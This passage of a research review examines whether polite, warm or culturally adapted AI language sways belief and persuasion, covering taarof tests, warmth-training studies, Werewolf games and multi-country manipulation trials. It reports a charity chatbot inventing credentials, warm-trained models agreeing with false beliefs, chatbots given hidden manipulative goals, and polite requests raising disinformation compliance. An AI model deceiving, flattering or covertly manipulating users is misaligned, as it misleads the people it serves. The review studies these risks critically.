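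However, a near-native score on this test does not establish near-native skill, because the training and test scenarios draw on the same 30 types of taarof, and the model gave only one reply per scenario, while real taarof can involve several rounds of offering and refusing. Some models also gave the expected reply for the wrong reason. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku did better when the other person was a woman, and often justified their replies with stereotypes, such as that men should pay. An Iranian reader might be put off by such a reply even if it was correct.

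Taarof also complicates the distinction between tone and content. "Thank you so much" accepts the offer, while "No, please let me pay" refuses it. A model that adapts to Persian custom therefore has to change what it says, and sometimes say things that are not literally true. An experiment that varies only the tone would exclude much of what makes taarof distinctive.

### Newer models

The taarof scores are for models from 2024, and newer models may well do better. No one seems to have rerun the test on models from 2026, but other tests from that year give a partial picture.

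*LoSoNA* (2026) tests whether models, including the most recent leading ones, adapt to the unwritten rules of a particular group chat. Compared with a naive baseline, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 corrected 7 of its 25 failures but newly failed 3 of the 13 cases it had got right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 corrected three and newly failed three. These results show that strong models can still misread a group, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers had screened the cases against another model's answers. The conversations were also synthetic and all in English, so the test does not cover the manners of different language communities. The paper lists more effective social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) among the risks of better adaptation.

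*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that developers can train small models to follow many cultures' customs at once. The researchers gathered 1,636 norms from existing collections and turned them into 4,192 questions about social situations in 19 cultures. The questions do not state the norm, so a model has to infer it. The researchers then built a reward model, a program that scores how culturally appropriate a reply is. During training, a model wrote several replies to each question, the reward model scored them, and the training made the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

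Training with an additional reward for basing replies on the relevant norm raised the score of the small Chinese model Qwen3-4B from 3.27 to 3.86 on a five-point scale of appropriateness. A general-purpose reward model raised it only to 3.52. On a second test of cultural behaviour, which used a different scale, the general-purpose reward lowered the model's score from 56 to 24, while the cultural reward raised it to 60. Training a model to give generally good answers can therefore make it worse at following local customs.

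The gain on the five-point scale is partly circular, because a language model graded both the replies used to train the reward model and the final test. Its grades agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other, but training may still have taught Qwen3-4B to write the kind of reply that grader scores highly. The second test is a better check, and its results were uneven. One of the three trained models gained 14 points, Qwen3-4B gained 4, and the larger Qwen3-8B lost 1.

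Models may not even need retraining to learn a culture's norms. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) placed small open models in simulated conversations with characters from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. The model's task was to get something from the character, such as a favour or an agreement, which it could do only by respecting a norm that nobody explained. After each conversation, the model received a score for its conduct, wrote down the norms it had inferred, and consulted these notes in later conversations. The notes generally improved the models' conduct, including in new scenarios and in simulations in five languages.

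This design is more worrying than a fixed set of national manners because an operator could let a chatbot learn from its customers which approach gets results. But the simulation makes learning easier than it would be in life, because real customers do not give a conduct score after each conversation, and a language model played both the characters and the judge.

Relying on model judges is a particular problem for languages with grammatical levels of respect. Korean speakers, for instance, choose between verb endings such as the polite *haeyo* form and the more formal *hapsyo* form. *LoCar* (2026), a test for voice assistants in cars, found that model judges often confused the two. Adding a simple program that checks sentence endings raised agreement with human judges on these forms from 0.69 to 0.94. A model judge that misses a wrong ending could give full marks to a message that a Korean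 reader would immediately find odd.

Japanese raises the same problem, which a new test called J-PragEval addresses directly. According to *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), in one of its tasks the model reads who is speaking to whom, for example a junior employee to a client's senior manager, and chooses the right verb form from options that all mean the same thing. This separates tone from content more cleanly than taarof allows. A fraudster would need a similar skill to write a respectful letter in Japanese, although choosing the right form from a list is easier than writing the letter. The first version has only 56 items per task, and independent annotation by native speakers is still in preparation.

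The claim that models can produce the politeness a culture expects is much better supported than it was in 2023. The evidence is strongest for specially trained small models tested on specific customs. There is little evidence for the leading models as the public uses them, and even less for long conversations.

### An early attempt to train for polite persuasion

Researchers had already combined politeness and persuasion before the 2023 warning. In *PEPDS*, Mishra, Samad and colleagues (2022) built a chatbot to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children, and made politeness a training target. The system is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than today's.

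The chatbot first learned from 1,017 conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to donate. It then went through further training, in which a reward function scored its candidate replies:

R = 0.3 × R₁ + 0.3 × R₂ + 0.2 × R₃ + 0.1 × R₄ + 0.1 × R₅

R₁ rewards the right persuasion strategy, R₂ the right emotion, R₃ a consistent politeness strategy, and R₄ coherence with the conversation. R₅ is meant to discourage repetition. A separate model then rewrote any replies that lacked empathy.

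R₃ is meant to reward the chatbot for using the same strategy as the human persuader did at that point in the original conversation (positive politeness, negative politeness or a hint), not for being more polite. The printed equation does not quite do this, because it subtracts twice the summed probabilities of all the strategies, which always comes to 2, so the description in words is a better guide. Politeness has less weight than persuasion or emotion. If each part scored 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, a reply that matched only on persuasion and emotion would score 0.6 overall, and one that matched only on politeness would score 0.2.

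Mishra and colleagues compared two versions of their system with two earlier chatbots, ARDM and RFI, on how often people agreed to donate.

| System | Main features | Donation rate |
|---|---|---|
| ARDM | Language model trained on the conversations | 0.50 |
| RFI | Adds training against repetition and inconsistency | 0.61 |
| PDS | Uses the five-part reward | 0.64 |
| PEPDS | Adds the empathy rewriting | 0.67 |

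This table doesn't show that politeness increases donations. The step from 0.61 to 0.64 introduced rewards for persuasion, emotion and politeness together, so any of them could be responsible for the increase. The last step, from 0.64 to 0.67, added empathy and left the politeness reward unchanged.

The differences are also small. With 40 dialogues judged, 3 percentage points is about one dialogue, and even the 17 points between the oldest and newest systems is only about seven. If the judges assessed 40 separate dialogues for each system, even the larger gap could fairly easily arise by chance. The three judges were colleagues of the system's developers in the research group and had experience of similar tasks, so they were hardly typical of people a charity might approach.

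Mishra and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. It did not isolate the effect of politeness, because no version removed politeness alone. The only result they reported from it was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The full reward scored 11.07, compared with 11.12 for a version without the emotion and politeness rewards. These scores do not show whether either reward affected donations. In a separate search, another set of weights scored very slightly better than the chosen one.

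It is unclear whether the politeness reward made the chatbot's politeness more appropriate. Its replies matched the human persuader's strategy in 41% of cases, with only three possible strategies, and the paper gives no corresponding figure for the earlier chatbots.

One of the published conversations is more relevant to the warning than the donation rates are. When the user asked whether the charity was legitimate, the chatbot said it was and added, "I have been working with them for the past two years now." This was false, but nobody had told the chatbot to lie. It had learned from conversations between people, some of whom may truthfully have said such things. The user rated the conversation 5 out of 5 for persuasiveness and offered 50 cents. The conversation is an example of a courteous, persuasive system inventing credentials when a user had doubts, though one case cannot establish that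 the false claim persuaded the user or that politeness made it more believable.

### Why ability does not show an effect on people

PEPDS is the only system here whose developers recorded anything like a decision by the person it was talking to. The other studies compare replies with a standard, such as a rater's opinion or a written norm, and no one in them could be misled. Zhao and Hawkins told their evaluators how many hearts the poem had earned, so a tactful reply could not give them a false idea of its quality. In the taarof test and the simulated conversations, the judge was a language model.

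A higher score on such tests also doesn't correspond to a known amount of influence. Native speakers met the taarof expectation only 82% of the time, so an occasional lapse presumably doesn't mark someone as a foreigner. A model that scores 60% might be good enough for a fraudster if readers forgive small slips, while one that scores 95% might not be if its one mistake is serious, such as addressing a customer's grandmother too casually.

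## Experiments that change only the tone

In two experiments from 2026, a chatbot gave people the same false information in either a plainer or a friendlier tone. Other researchers have studied how tone affects language models themselves, both what they write and what they accept from others.

### Resisting a push and doubting a fact

Research on tone and persuasion is older than chatbots. Jenkins and Dragojevic (2013) used politeness theory to examine why people resist forceful wording, which threatens their negative face (their desire not to be imposed on).

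This kind of resistance is different from disbelief. A smoker may ignore a doctor who barks "Stop smoking" and still accept that smoking causes cancer. Gentler wording could reduce resistance without making a false statement more believable, so experiments need to measure resistance and belief separately.

### A chatty health assistant

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar measured belief. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy, according to the university's account of the study (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

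Some participants used a highly conversational version of the assistant and others a plainer one. According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the conversational version greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. Everyone saw the same scripted dialogue, and the false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

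Participants trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The chatty style made the assistant seem less like a machine, but not more accurate or objective.

This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because participants rated both their trust in the assistant and how machine-like it seemed after the same conversation. Someone who trusted the assistant for another reason might also have rated it as less machine-like.

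The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of politeness, because greetings and small talk, which are forms of positive politeness, varied together with a good memory and a typing effect, which are not. Because the assistant always gave false information, the results can't show whether chattiness made people worse at telling true from false or just more trusting of everything.

The second half of the experiment concerned fact-checking. One group had no way to check the information, and another saw a cue about verification but couldn't act on it. A third group had to click a button to check, and a fourth could choose to. The cue alone made almost no difference, but people who ran the check found the information less credible. Of the 122 people who had a choice, 61 ran the check. Those 61 may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the compulsory check is better evidence of what checking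 does.

### A warm chatbot with right and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested true information as well as false. They asked 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong.

Participants used either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The researchers produced the warm answers by having a model rewrite the neutral ones, so that only the style would differ. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also look for information elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

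The table shows how warmth changed the odds of each outcome, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A figure of 1 in the table means warmth didn't change the odds.

| Chatbot's suggestion | Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Participant chose the chatbot's answer | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Wrong | Participant chose the correct answer | 0.7 | 0.347 |
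| Right | Participant chose the chatbot's answer | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| All | Participant chose the chatbot's answer | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| All | Participant chose the correct answer | 1.2 | 0.225 |

The first row is the main finding. For someone who would accept a neutral chatbot's wrong answer half the time, doubled odds mean accepting a warm chatbot's wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The estimate is imprecise, however, and the data are compatible with anything from a very slight increase to nearly four times the odds. Its p-value is the only one of the five below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for running five tests.

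Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases reliance on wrong answers. Warmth had almost the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right (third row), so people may have gone along with the friendlier chatbot more often whether or not its answers were correct.

Warmth did not detectably reduce the number of correct answers, possibly because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also did not detectably change whether people checked other sources. That depended mostly on the person, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did.

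The chatbots differed fairly little in warmth. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm one 5.7 and the neutral one 4.8, so even the neutral chatbot seemed rather warm. Using a curt chatbot instead of the neutral one might have produced a larger difference.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that models made more mistakes after being trained to use a warm tone. *Nature* published the final version as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), where sycophancy means agreeing with users' false beliefs.

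Warmth and politeness overlap, but each can exist without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as how much its replies lead users to infer good intentions. They increased it with expressions of empathy, informal and validating language, and words such as "we", which resemble positive politeness. Negative politeness is often distant, as in a formal apology from a bank.

The researchers' measure of warmth gives higher scores to wording that sounds like a friend and lower scores to wording that sounds like a stranger, so it differs from a measure of politeness. A respectful letter to an elderly stranger in Japan could score as cold even if it was what custom required, and making it warmer might make it less polite.

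The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning. They checked a sample of 50, then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions.

| Test | What it covers | Increase in errors after warm training (percentage points) |
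|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by 7.4 points on average, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. The paper's headline figure of 10 to 30 points is well above this average for plain questions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, but narrowed to 5.2 points when the user was deferential to the model. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one sympathised and agreed.

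The training examples were supposed to change only the tone, but the content of the models' answers changed too. In Carcassi and Franke's account of politeness, kindness similarly affects what speakers choose to convey as well as how they word it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this habit from human conversations, where warmth and honesty are often in tension. The 2025 version also warned that bad actors could use empathetic models to exploit vulnerable users. Like the 2023 warning, this was a prediction that the study did not test. No users took part in the tests, so the results show that warmth can go with more false answers, but not that people believe those answers.

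### Did warmth cause the errors?

Almost any training can have side effects on a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

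The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13 points. Instructing models to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than training them to be warm did.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that these checks lack a neutral comparison. They trained some models on a warm version of 15,870 conversations from the same source, and others on the original wording. If warmth caused the drop in scores, training on the original wording should have lowered them less. The table shows the average change in score across the three question-answering tests that both studies used (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA).

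| Model | Original wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training in the original wording was almost as harmful as warm training for two models and more harmful for the third. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data, which consist of long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions. A model may therefore get worse at the tests whatever tone it learns.

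The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, so the training by itself had more opportunity to do damage, and their Llama and Qwen models were smaller than the models in the cold check. A concise, direct style may also help with factual questions, so the cold training could have hidden some of the damage. A neutral version of the original experiment, with the same models and the same 1,617 conversations, would help settle the question.

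Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. This time, warm training changed TruthfulQA scores by no more than 2 points. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. When the training instead used a tone suited to each subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support, MASK scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points.

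This result weakens the claim in the paper's title. It would be consistent with a model that can still give the correct facts but abandons them more easily when someone challenges them. The evidence is incomplete because this second experiment had no neutral version. GPT-4o also wrote new replies for each tone, so their content may have differed too. The paper's separate test of sycophancy can't add much, because the original models resisted agreeing with the user in only about 4% to 6% of cases, which left little room for them to get worse.

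These trained models are small or date from 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. They were often sycophantic but rarely cold when given ordinary instructions. An instruction to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but they also failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings when they should have. In a smaller test with four models, even an instruction that expressly allowed warmth increased these failures in two of them.

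### Models as listeners

If politeness works on people partly by making them like the speaker, it may not work on a machine. Li and colleagues tested this with the party game Werewolf. Two of the seven players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Language models played every role and regularly rated one another's reliability from 1 to 10.

The researchers recorded 30 games and saved the state of play at the start of each day. They restarted a game from a saved point, reworded everything one player said that day, and let the others respond. For example, "vote to execute P2" became "let's stick together on this one and vote to execute P2", followed by the same reason. Because everything before the first reworded remark was identical, any systematic difference afterwards should come from the wording.

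The experiment used DeepSeek's chat model, which does not always respond the same way to the same text, so the researchers also replayed each day without any rewording. In these unchanged replays, 16% of votes differed from the original game and reliability ratings moved by an average of 0.62 points. Without this comparison, they could have mistaken ordinary randomness for an effect of politeness.

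Of the 4,335 replays, 2,890 belonged to the politeness experiment, and the rest tested simpler and richer vocabulary. The researchers made the chosen player direct with everyone, friendly with everyone, or friendly only with the players it trusted or distrusted. None of these changes moved ratings by more than 0.01 points beyond the unchanged replays, and none detectably affected votes. Being direct with everyone changed 2.3 percentage points more of the players' night-time actions, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Friendliness may have backfired slightly, since it lowered the villagers' trust in the speaker by 0.08 points in an exploratory analysis.

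The main weakness is the narrow range of manners tested. Only 1 of 13 hints had kept its meaning in the researchers' own check, so they left hints out of the replays. They also left out negative politeness, because hedging makes a speaker sound less certain as well as more polite. The null result therefore applies only to friendliness compared with directness. The directness setting also changed little, since 88% of remarks that could threaten face were already direct in ordinary play.

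In ordinary play, werewolves had the most to gain from charm because they had to deceive the other players. Yet 87% of their remarks were direct, about the same as for the other roles, and the differences between roles were no larger than chance would produce. At least in this game, a model with a reason to deceive did not become more polite without instruction.

Other features of tone can also affect models. Li and colleagues report that Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. being an expert*, found some models more likely to accept false claims in a formal, sophisticated register. In Li and colleagues' own work, richer vocabulary did not increase trust, but a Werewolf player can compare a claim with rival claims and with the record of the game. A model that receives a single confident statement may have less to check it against. Formality also differs from politeness, although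 the two are hard to separate in languages such as Korean.

### Courtesy towards a model

Users can also be polite to a model to get it to comply with a request. Vinay and colleagues (2025) tested this with 19,800 requests for disinformation on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, according to the University of Zurich's *New Study Reveals Politeness Can Amplify AI-Generated Disinformation*. Four OpenAI models complied more often with polite requests. Rude requests reduced compliance, particularly in the older models.

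This result concerns how easily someone can obtain disinformation, not whether the text is polite or believable. The newest of the four models was GPT-4, from 2023, so the result may not hold for current models.

The effect of courtesy also varies by language. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, asked five models harmless questions in English, Hindi and Spanish, using five tones. Their set of 1,500 questions is called PLUM. They scored 22,500 replies from 0 to 1 by averaging eight automatic measures, such as coherence, grammar and readability. The table averages their published scores across the five models.

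| Tone of the question | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive politeness | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Negative politeness | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Direct | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Rude and challenging | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Rude and condescending | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

On average, directness worked best in English, deference in Hindi and a rude challenge in Spanish, but the models differed. In English, only Claude did best with positive politeness, while Gemini and Llama did best with rude questions. These differences fit poorly with the paper's summary, which recommends courtesy or directness for English.

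None of the eight measures accounts for whether a reply is true, so a fluent falsehood could score highly. The readability formula was designed for English, which makes comparisons between languages doubtful. The paper's example of positive politeness, "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?", is closer to what Brown and Levinson call negative politeness. Still, the results suggest that a finding about tone in English may not hold in another language, which is also a reason for caution about Vinay and colleagues' result.

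### How the results fit together

When chatbots were wrong, people trusted or agreed with the friendlier ones more, but friendlier Werewolf players gained no extra trust or agreement from other models. The human results matter more for the 2023 warning, which is mainly about people, but they are modest. One study changed several features at once, and the other depends on a single result that only just reached significance. The Werewolf study is more precise, but its models may lack whatever makes people respond to a friendly tone.

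Yazan and colleagues' estimates suggest that warmth helps true and false answers about equally. If so, warmth gives a deceiver no advantage over an honest speaker, but it would still do harm wherever wrong answers are common.

The dispute about training affects estimates of how much harm warmth does. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and users accept half of them, which leaves them with 10 false beliefs. If warmth raises acceptance to two-thirds, as in the earlier illustration, the number rises to about 13. If warmth also adds 7.4 errors, the average increase Ibrahim and colleagues found, the number rises to about 18. If Shi and colleagues are right that warmth is not the root cause of the extra errors, it stays closer to 13. These figures combine different models and questions, so they only illustrate how the two effects could add up.

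The two experiments on people give some support to the idea that a pleasant tone makes people more likely to believe a false answer. They can't show that cultural fit adds anything, because neither compared local manners with equally friendly foreign ones.

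## Experiments on cultural fit and on persuasion in several countries

Marketing researchers have studied cultural fit for decades, usually by matching a message to a culture's values rather than its manners. For example, they might advertise running shoes to an individualist audience as a way to stand out, and to a collectivist audience as the shoes the whole team wears. If matching values makes a message more persuasive, matching local politeness might too.

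### Advertisements that match a culture's values

Hornikx and O'Keefe (2009) pooled experiments on culturally adapted advertisements in a meta-analysis. Janssen (2019), in *The effectiveness of adapting advertising appeals to cultural values*, reports that the adapted advertisements were more persuasive and better liked on average, especially when they appealed to individualism or collectivism.

The effect was small. The average correlation between adaptation and persuasion was 0.081 in experiments whose authors shared the audience's culture and 0.041 in the others. If equal numbers of people saw each version of an advertisement and half of all viewers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.081 would mean that the adapted version persuaded about 54% of its viewers and the unadapted one about 46%. With a correlation of 0.041, the figures would be about 52% and 48%. The difference between the two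 correlations could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that cultural insiders adapt messages better than outsiders do.

A later meta-analysis of 25 years of experiments found that adapting advertisements to cultural values works, but not reliably (*Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable*, 2023). In Western Europe, for example, adaptation seems not to work. Janssen found no effect on Dutch participants, using material from an earlier study that had found very strong effects in China and the United States. Inviting participants to think actively about the advertisement before judging it made no difference. Hornikx also found no effect in *The potential effect of cultural priming on the effectiveness of cultural value adaptation in Western Europe*, even after bringing participants' culture to mind (priming).

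These results are only a rough guide to politeness, because adapting an advertisement to cultural values changes its content and not just its tone. "Stand out" and "fit in", for example, offer the buyer different things. A letter with the wrong form of address can also offend readers, while an advertisement with the wrong values may only leave them indifferent. Manners could therefore matter more than values, but the advertising experiments cannot show whether they do.

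Few trials have tested messages that a model tailored to a culture. In *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads for Somali American Adolescents*, cultural tailoring was associated with a stronger intention to join a health programme (a coefficient of 0.38, p = 0.05). The coefficient fell to 0.23 and was no longer significant when the analysis allowed the effect to depend on whether the advertisement also suited the teenagers' stage of development. The main analysis explained 76% of the variation in intentions, but only 51% after a correction for the number of factors, which suggests that the study had few participants for so many factors. The study also measured the teenagers' intentions, which may differ from what they went on to do.

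### One model in Britain, the United States and India

Akbulut and colleagues tested a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in three countries. Their nine experiments, published in March 2026, involved 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. They then decided whether to act on it. The experiments covered three domains:

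- **Public policy:** Participants considered a national policy. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus on their choice.
- **Health:** Participants chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of a bonus for a trial supply.

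The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

About a third of the participants talked to a chatbot instructed to manipulate them, and another third talked to one that had only a hidden goal. The rest had no chatbot and instead turned over flip cards with short arguments that also favoured one side.

The table gives two of the four outcomes as percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who at first disagreed with the position the chatbot or the cards favoured.

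| Domain | Outcome | Flip cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Spent money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots had their largest effect in finance. In health, the chatbot that had only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and not very knowledgeable, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be a side effect of the model's safety training on medical topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. The measured effect of a chatbot therefore depends partly on what researchers compare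 it with.

The comparison with flip cards also does not isolate manipulation, because a chatbot, unlike a card, can answer questions and respond to objections. The difference between the two chatbots is more informative on this point.

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the public policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use such cues and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. But none of the four public policy outcomes differed detectably between the two chatbots. Across all three domains, the chatbots differed significantly in only 3 of 12 comparisons.

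The counts of cues are approximate because the model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear cases but only 57% on a set of harder ones. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and may have backfired, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change. These correlations do not establish cause, since a chatbot might appeal to fear because a participant was already resisting.

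*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 233 people. Participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with a neutral agent, an agent with a covert aim, or an agent with a covert aim and a set of psychological tactics. Both manipulative agents moved people towards harmful options more often than the neutral one, and the tactics added little to this effect.

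These results make polite manipulation more plausible in one respect, because a chatbot that calmly argues one side may change as many minds as one that frightens people or makes them feel guilty. If so, an operator with a hidden goal would have little reason to give up politeness. But neither study varied how polite the agents were, so the results do not show that politeness made them more persuasive.

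### Reading the differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the public policy and health experiments, the participants in India were more likely to sign up for something or part with money, even though fewer of them became more convinced of a view they already held.

Britain and the United States were more alike. The paper's text reports no significant difference in 9 of 14 comparisons, but four outcomes in three domains make only 12. The full list in the appendix has 12 comparisons, 7 without a significant difference and 5 with one. Three of those five are in public policy, and the other two concern money, one in finance and one in health. The paper is still right that most comparisons between the two countries found no significant difference.

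It is tempting to read the Indian results as evidence that manipulation has to suit the culture. The experiments cannot support that reading, because much more than culture varied between the countries:

- **Topics:** Indians discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers. Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and facial recognition by the police.
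- **Stakes:** In the public policy experiments, the bonus was £3 in Britain, $3 in the United States and ₹180 in India, which is worth about $2.
- **Participants:** The researchers recruited through crowd-working platforms. People who do paid online tasks in India may differ from the general population in other ways than their British counterparts do.

The comparisons between countries also pool all three conditions, including the flip cards, so they measure how often people in each country took an action, such as donating, and not how much the chatbot contributed. As an invented example, suppose 30% of Indians donate after reading the cards and 34% after talking to the chatbot, compared with 10% and 14% of Britons. Indians donate much more often, but the chatbot adds 4 percentage points in both countries.

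Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another, which is a sensible warning for anyone who tests a model only on Americans. Their study does not show whether a more Indian style of politeness would have made the chatbot more or less effective in India, because no participant there saw the same arguments in two different styles.

### More facts or a better fit

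In a rival explanation of AI persuasion, fit of any kind matters little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They told the model what the participant already thought and why, trained models on conversations that included such details, or used a second program to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence had a larger effect, moving opinions 2.29 points further than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as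 possible.

The researchers then measured information density by counting the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight persuasion strategies they had tried, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, personalisation had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models trained for conversation by their developers, with or without extra training.

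Extra claims could distort an experiment on politeness. At the same rate, a courteous reply with three more claims than a blunt one should move opinions by roughly 0.9 points more, twice the average benefit of personalisation, even if the courtesy itself has no effect.

When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large open model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

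One of the eight strategies was deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judgement and draws out the other person's experiences. It did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. This is weak evidence against the idea that rapport is what changes minds, although an instruction to listen changes what a model talks about as well as its tone.

Cultural fit may still affect persuasion despite this evidence. The personalisation used people's opinions, age, gender and politics, and knowing these is different from knowing how to address someone. All the participants were in Britain. The researchers also varied the number of claims indirectly, by changing the model's instructions or training, which could also have affected other things, such as how confident the model sounded.

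Other research is more favourable to personalisation. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements generally worked better than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence on language models as mixed, since messages tailored to people's personality or values can do better than generic ones, but some large studies found little benefit.

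*The Influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) combined 133 samples from 22 countries. In collectivist societies, appeals to emotion worked better than appeals to beliefs, while in individualist societies the two worked about equally well. Filling a conversation with facts might therefore be less of an advantage in collectivist countries than in individualist ones like Britain.

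Lin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the AI agents persuaded effectively by presenting relevant facts and evidence. This suggests that the British result holds in at least some other countries. Polish has separate formal and familiar forms of address, so it would be a good language for varying politeness while keeping the facts the same.

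### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provided better evidence on information by limiting how much the AI could write. The study compared several leading models with human persuaders in text conversations, mostly about ten British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising company. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

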